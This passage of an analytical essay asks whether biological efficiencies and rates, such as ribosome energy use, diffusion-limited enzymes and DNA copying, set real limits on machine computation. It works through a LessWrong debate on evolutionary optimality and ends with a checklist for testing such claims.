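For the next few years, the limits are more ordinary ones, such as chip production and electricity supply. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* identifies two bottlenecks in chip production, which are fast memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to processors in a single module. It estimates that a network of data centres across the United States could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts for one training run, and that anyone who wanted much more would have to plan new power stations three to five years ahead. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*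 reports that the power capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

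## When a biological figure does and does not bind machines

The physical limits on machines are far above anything that life does. A biological figure can therefore set a lower limit only if something about life shows that machines could do no better. People who argue for such a ceiling usually reason from evolution: living things have had four billion years to improve and perform some task at rate or efficiency X, so machines cannot exceed X. This inference needs four premises:

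1. Machines would do the same task, and the claim counts it in the same way for both.
2. Machines would work under the same constraints, such as temperature and materials.
3. Evolution has reached the optimum under those constraints.
4. Machines would have no more energy, matter or time than life has.

If any of these four premises is false, a machine might exceed X without contradicting anything known about biology. A claim about total operations per second depends on all four, while a claim about efficiency depends little on the fourth because it already divides by the energy used.

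### The strongest case for a ceiling

Evidence supports the third premise. A microbe that needs less energy to grow can leave more descendants. At today's rate of 1.7 × 10³⁰ new cells a year, prokaryotes would have produced about 7 × 10³⁹ cells for natural selection to act on in four billion years. All prokaryotes make proteins with ribosomes, which use only about 26 times the theoretical minimum energy for each amino acid.

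The size of the possible savings strengthens the case. By England's figures, a dividing *E. coli* gives off as much energy as about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ ATP molecules supply, and it has 1.6 × 10⁹ peptide bonds. If it could add each amino acid with three ATP instead of four, it would save

1.6 × 10⁹ ÷ (1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 8%

of its energy. Suppose that this gave a mutant 8% more offspring in each generation. Its descendants would grow from one cell in ten billion to half the population in about 300 generations, which takes bacteria weeks or months. Biologists know of no organism that has made this saving. A cheaper method is therefore probably very hard to reach by mutation, or it would make protein synthesis slower or less accurate.

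Some enzymes are also about as fast as they can be. An enzyme cannot convert molecules faster than they drift into it, a ceiling biochemists call the diffusion limit. *How far can you go?* lists five enzymes at or near this limit, including carbonic anhydrase, which helps blood carry carbon dioxide. Each enzyme can convert about 1,000 molecules a second when those molecules are at a concentration of one micromole per litre. *Enzyme Catalytic Parameters and Evolution Across the Dissipation Plane* (Juretić and Bruvo Mađarić, 2026) likewise reports that some bacterial and human enzymes approach fundamental physical limits.

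### A debate about whether evolution finds the best designs

Jacob Cannell thinks that brains are close to the best practical 10-watt computers. He has also written, more generally, that evolution reliably finds Pareto-optimal designs, which can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. His examples were cells, brains and eyes, which can detect single photons. Noosphere89 (2022), in *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?*, asked readers of the forum LessWrong whether Cannell was right. Noosphere89 interpreted the claim more broadly, to mean that living things come within a factor of ten of the best possible design.

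For cells, Cannell used an estimate that *E. coli* gives off 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ watts and takes 2,400 seconds to copy itself:

1.4 × 10⁻¹³ W × 2,400 s ÷ (2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹¹ bits

By the Landauer bound, this is the most information the cell could write with that energy. Published estimates of a bacterium's information content range from 10¹¹ to 10¹³ bits, so Cannell concluded that the cell replicates using close to the minimum energy.

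A commenter called Algon objected that such estimates include the exact position of every component, when a bacterium only has to make a working cell. Cannell agreed that the published numbers were probably too high, but only by a factor of ten or so. The upper end of the estimates, 10¹³ bits, must be wrong if the bound applies in this way, because writing that many bits would take more than 80 times the energy that the cell gives off. The result also depends heavily on what the cell has to specify. If only the genome counts, *E. coli* has to specify 9.2 million bits (4.6 million base pairs at two bits each), and it uses about 13,000 times the minimum energy.

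Steven Byrnes pointed to invasive species, whose rapid spread often shows that no local species was fully using the opportunities there. The commenter Shmi noted that no land animal evolved wheels, even on flat steppes where rolling would be more efficient than walking. ChristianKl cited a company that had made poplar trees grow faster by adding genes from pumpkins and green algae. The better genes already existed in nature, but poplars had no way to acquire them.

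Charlie Steiner argued that evolution is good at finding solutions but depends heavily on where it starts. Humans get scurvy because their ancestors' food supplied plenty of vitamin C, so there was little selection against mutations that broke the gene for making it. He also observed that no animal gets energy from its food by nuclear fusion, which he said left animals 11 orders of magnitude short of the best use of matter. The gap is between seven and eight orders of magnitude, since fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6 × 10¹⁴ joules and respiring a kilogram of sugar releases about 1.6 × 10⁷. Cannell replied that a cell-sized machine made of common elements might have no way to use fusion.

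Cannell and Steiner also disagreed about the human retina, where nerve cells lie in front of the light-detecting cells. Biologists once considered this a design flaw. Cannell argued that it leaves room for nerve cells that compress the image before sending it down the optic nerve. Steiner answered that the space saved matters most in small eyes, and that in eyes as large as ours the nerve cells could sit behind the light-detecting cells. Cannell's explanation makes the flaw less obvious, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is the best possible.

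The biomedical engineering student DirectedEvolution made two more general objections. The energy in one ATP molecule is almost 30 times the Landauer bound, so in theory cells could copy with a tenth of the energy. Published examples may also be biased, because a journal may be less interested in a badly designed enzyme than in a nearly perfect one. Cannell thought an inefficient enzyme would be more likely to attract attention because it would be more surprising.

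Noosphere89 concluded that biology often finds designs that are roughly Pareto-optimal, but not the best possible ones, and that reversible or quantum computers would do much better. Cannell answered that copying a cell means putting randomly arranged raw materials into a particular order, which erases information about the old arrangement, so reversible computing cannot avoid the energy requirement. His answer may hold for copying cells, but it doesn't apply to a computer doing arithmetic, so it doesn't show that chips face the same limits. Cannell himself wrote that his argument concerned only biological goals and that human uses of biology were irrelevant to it.

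### Where natural selection stops

Natural selection stops short of perfecting organisms, at a limit evolutionary biologists call the drift barrier. Chance also affects which organisms reproduce, and in a population of effective size N, it usually outweighs selection when a mutation changes the number of offspring by less than about one part in N. For example, a mutation that saved *E. coli* one ATP molecule per division would reduce its energy use by one part in 19 billion. Even in a population of a billion, whether that mutation spread would depend almost entirely on luck.

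Li, Baehr and colleagues (2025), in *A narrow range of transcript-error rates across the Tree of Life*, write that nobody has yet found a cellular feature that natural selection has pushed to a physical limit. Their clearest evidence is that the mutation rate in DNA copying varies about a thousandfold between species. A physical limit on accuracy should be the same in every cell, so most species cannot have reached it. Species with smaller populations tend to have higher mutation rates, as the drift-barrier hypothesis predicts.

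Li and colleagues also measured errors in copying DNA into RNA. Cells make between one and ten errors per million letters, which in most single-celled species is more than 10,000 times the mutation rate of their DNA. Speed doesn't explain the higher error rate, because bacteria make RNA more slowly than they copy DNA. The drift barrier doesn't fully explain it either. The error rate varies only about fivefold across the species studied, and Li and colleagues' model, based on drift and cell biology, accounted for just 20% of the variation.

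The enzymes at the diffusion limit, which seem to be exceptions to the statement that no cellular feature has reached a physical limit, are rare and catalyse fairly simple reactions. *How far can you go?* reports that most enzymes are far slower than diffusion would allow, probably because there was little selection for speed or because small mutations could not lead to a better design. According to *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, enzymes in secondary metabolism, which is further from a cell's basic energy supply, are on average about 30 times less efficient than those in central metabolism. Larger structures can also fall short of the best design. For example, most birds have not evolved the best wing shapes for flight, according to the University of Bristol's *Most birds have not evolved optimal wing-shapes for flight, study finds*.

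The drift barrier cannot explain why cells still use four ATP per amino acid, because the advantage of an 8% energy saving is much too large for random drift to cancel. *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* adds that very large populations may come close to perfection where chemistry allows, and bacterial populations are among the largest. More likely, no series of small, useful mutations leads from the present ribosome to one that uses less ATP. Changing the ribosome affects every protein in the cell at once, so most changes are harmful.

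Even a path of useful mutations may be too long to follow. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) proved this possible in a standard model where each gene's effect on reproduction depends on just two other genes. Evolution can start in places from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. If the number of steps doubled with each added gene, 40 genes would need about a trillion steps. Wolfram Science gives roughly the same number for the generations since life began, and argues that this is far too few to find optimal solutions to complex problems.

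This theorem is about the worst cases, and nobody has shown that real organisms face them. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) describes the question of path length as underexplored. If computer scientists are right that some of these search problems have no fast solution, engineers searching for the best combination of the same genes could get stuck too. But engineers, unlike evolution, can abandon the genes and start again with different parts.

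### Constraints and resources that machines do not share

Even a perfectly optimised cell would be optimal only for what cells have to do. It must grow, repair itself and copy every part it contains, all in warm water and mostly from a few common elements. England points out that *E. coli* also copes with many environments, so there is no reason to expect it to be perfect in any one of them. A chip is made in a factory from purified silicon with metal wires, and it runs in a dry case. Its designers can give up self-repair and self-copying in exchange for speed.

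Chemistry may also allow better cells. Kempes and colleagues think a more efficient chemical process is conceivable, but judging the ribosome would require knowing how well other possible chemistries could have done. They add that much of Earth's biomass is in the smallest cells, which are the least efficient at building proteins, so the efficiency of the biosphere as a whole "could have been higher". However, they also note that a biosphere may need many kinds of organism to survive, including inefficient ones, in which case life as a whole could still be near its maximum efficiency.

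Removing one constraint can change what is optimal. DirectedEvolution cited a study of bacterial shapes that found nearly all the species examined were Pareto-optimal for swimming, sensing chemicals and ease of construction. Long, straight rods sense chemicals best but are hard to build. A company that wanted such rods could grow them in a tank with plenty of food, where the difficulty of building them would matter much less.

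The fourth premise, equal resources, fails because machines can use far more power than a brain but have far less than the whole biosphere. A brain runs on about 20 watts and, as an anonymous commenter in the LessWrong discussion noted, cannot use a gigawatt on a harder problem. A data centre can use a gigawatt, the power of 50 million brains. The world's data centres averaged 55 gigawatts in 2025, about a five-thousandth of the power life has for chemistry outside photosynthesis. Machines could therefore fall short of a biological total for decades just because nobody builds enough power stations, and that would not make the total a natural limit.

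### Engineered devices compared with living ones

Whether machines or animals fly more efficiently depends on how the task is defined. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with ten machines. Measured by mass times distance per unit of energy, which suits an airline, the best machine is 50 times as efficient as the best animal. Measured by distance per unit of energy, which suits a migrating insect, the best animal is about 200 times as efficient as the best machine, because a small body takes little energy to move.

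The ranking also depends on which machines the comparison includes. In an earlier version with nine machines, AI Impacts found the best animal ahead by a factor of 2 to 8 even when the measure included mass. Treating that result as a natural limit on flight would have been wrong by a factor of at least 100.

The argument about leaves and solar panels has the same problem. Cannell counted the share of light energy that reaches ATP, about 28%, while Byrnes counted the energy left in the plant. According to Scientific American, the answer depends on whether one wants electricity or stored fuel.

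Machines have a clearer advantage in arithmetic. A person who takes ten seconds to multiply 187 by 243 uses about 200 joules in the brain. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules to multiply two 16-bit numbers, which have roughly that precision. That is about 300 trillion times less energy. Even if only a thousandth of the brain's energy went into the calculation, the chip would be about 300 billion times as efficient. Optical fibres also carry signals at about 200 million metres a second, compared with about 100 metres a second for the fastest nerve fibres.

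Living things are still far ahead of machines at copying themselves. *E. coli* makes a complete new cell in 20 minutes in a rich broth of peptides and sugar, and can grow more slowly on just sugar and mineral salts. No machine can make all its own parts from raw materials. A chip needs a specialised factory, which in turn needs equipment and chemicals from many others. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the entire industry takes about nine months to double the world's AI computing capacity, some 20,000 times as long as the bacterium takes.

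There is no good reason to treat those 20 minutes as a limit either. The best candidate was England's formula linking heat to growth, and Kolchinsky showed that it cannot be a universal limit on replicators. He extended it to a population of n individuals, each copying itself at rate g and turning back into raw materials at rate δ:

entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g ÷ δ) + ln n

The right side keeps rising as the population grows, but making one more individual produces only a finite amount of entropy, so the usual reading of England's formula is wrong to assume that both rates stay constant.

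### Whether it is too soon to expect AI to match natural intelligence

Lloyd and Reilly compare life's 10⁵⁰ bio-ops with the text used to train language models. On that basis, they suggest that it is perhaps too soon to expect AI to be as efficient and sophisticated as the nervous system, the senses, or DNA repair in cells.

The number of bio-ops has little to do with intelligence. A forest performs more of them than the people living in it, but it isn't more sophisticated. Lloyd and Reilly write that most of the information processing in our bodies serves to keep cells alive and reproducing. Cotra estimates that nervous systems performed about 10⁴¹ operations during the evolution of intelligence, a billionth of the 10⁵⁰ bio-ops.

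Recent results in mathematics point the same way. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. At 8 × 10²⁴ bit operations a second, all the AI chips in the world running for a full year would perform

8 × 10²⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ s ≈ 2.5 × 10³² bit operations

A large training run takes 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 3 × 10²⁹ bit operations. By Laughlin's count, life performs about that many operations copying DNA in one second, and by Lloyd and Reilly's count, it performs more bio-ops than that every second. So machines can do some of the hardest intellectual work that humans do with a tiny fraction of the biosphere's operations.

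This doesn't refute everything Lloyd and Reilly say, because proving theorems differs from seeing, walking or repairing DNA. They may well be right about efficiency, since cells still use far less energy than chips for each molecular step. They also argue that developers are running out of digital text and will need other data to train robots and self-driving cars. That argument is more serious, but it concerns how much machines can learn about the physical world from the available data, which the number of chemical reactions in the history of life doesn't help determine.

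### A checklist for new claims

Anyone who meets a new claim of this kind can test it in seven steps:

1. Write down whether the claim limits total rate, efficiency or power, in what unit, and for which organisms.
2. Apply the energy test to the biological figure.
3. Check that the machine does the same task and that the claim counts both sides in the same way.
4. List the constraints that the organism has and the machine lacks.
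5. Look for evidence that natural selection favoured a higher figure and ran out of improvements.
6. Compare the energy, materials and time available to each side.
7. Find the physical limit for the task and see how far it is from the biological figure.

After four billion years of evolution, all organisms on Earth together copy DNA at 3 × 10²⁹ bit operations a second, but this doesn't show that computers on Earth can never go faster. The rate passes the energy test, since the copying needs only 6 × 10¹⁰ of the 2.8 × 10¹⁴ watts available. That also means life has enough energy to copy DNA almost 5,000 times as fast, so the rate isn't even a limit on life.

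Cells and computers also do different tasks: cells copy DNA, while computers mostly do arithmetic, and how to convert between the two is uncertain. Cells must also do this copying in water, with enzymes they make themselves, which are constraints that chips don't have.

The claim is weakest at the fifth step. Natural selection favours organisms that leave surviving offspring, and it favours copying DNA only as far as that helps them do so. A bacterium that copied its genome twice as often without dividing more would waste energy and lose out to its neighbours. Evolution has therefore never pushed the total rate of copying towards a maximum.

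Data centres already use nearly as much power as life uses to copy DNA, and people can build more of them. The physical limit on erasing bits with Earth's sunlight is about 200 million times the claimed ceiling. The claim therefore fails, although the figure is still a demanding benchmark for today's chips.

A biological figure is a much better guide to what is possible than to what is impossible. A ribosome works at ordinary temperatures and chooses one of 20 amino acids with 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. That is about 7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per bit, nearly 50,000 times less than an H100 uses per bit operation, which is evidence against the claim that today's chips are close to the best that matter can do. But a ribosome adds only about 20 amino acids a second, while an H100 goes through nearly two billion clock cycles in that time. The ribosome therefore shows that very low energy use is possible at low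 speed, but not whether it is possible at the speed of a chip.

Biological figures also serve as soft limits for machines that face the same constraints as a cell, such as redesigned bacteria or tiny medical devices that must copy themselves inside the body. DirectedEvolution, who disputed much of Cannell's case in *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?*, was still about 75% confident that nobody could copy DNA into RNA with much less energy than cells use. An engineer designing such a device should plan on a few ATP molecules for each link in a chain until someone demonstrates a method that uses less energy. Faster-growing poplars and sorghum show that engineers can sometimes improve on evolution even with a cell's own materials, but so far the gains have been modest.
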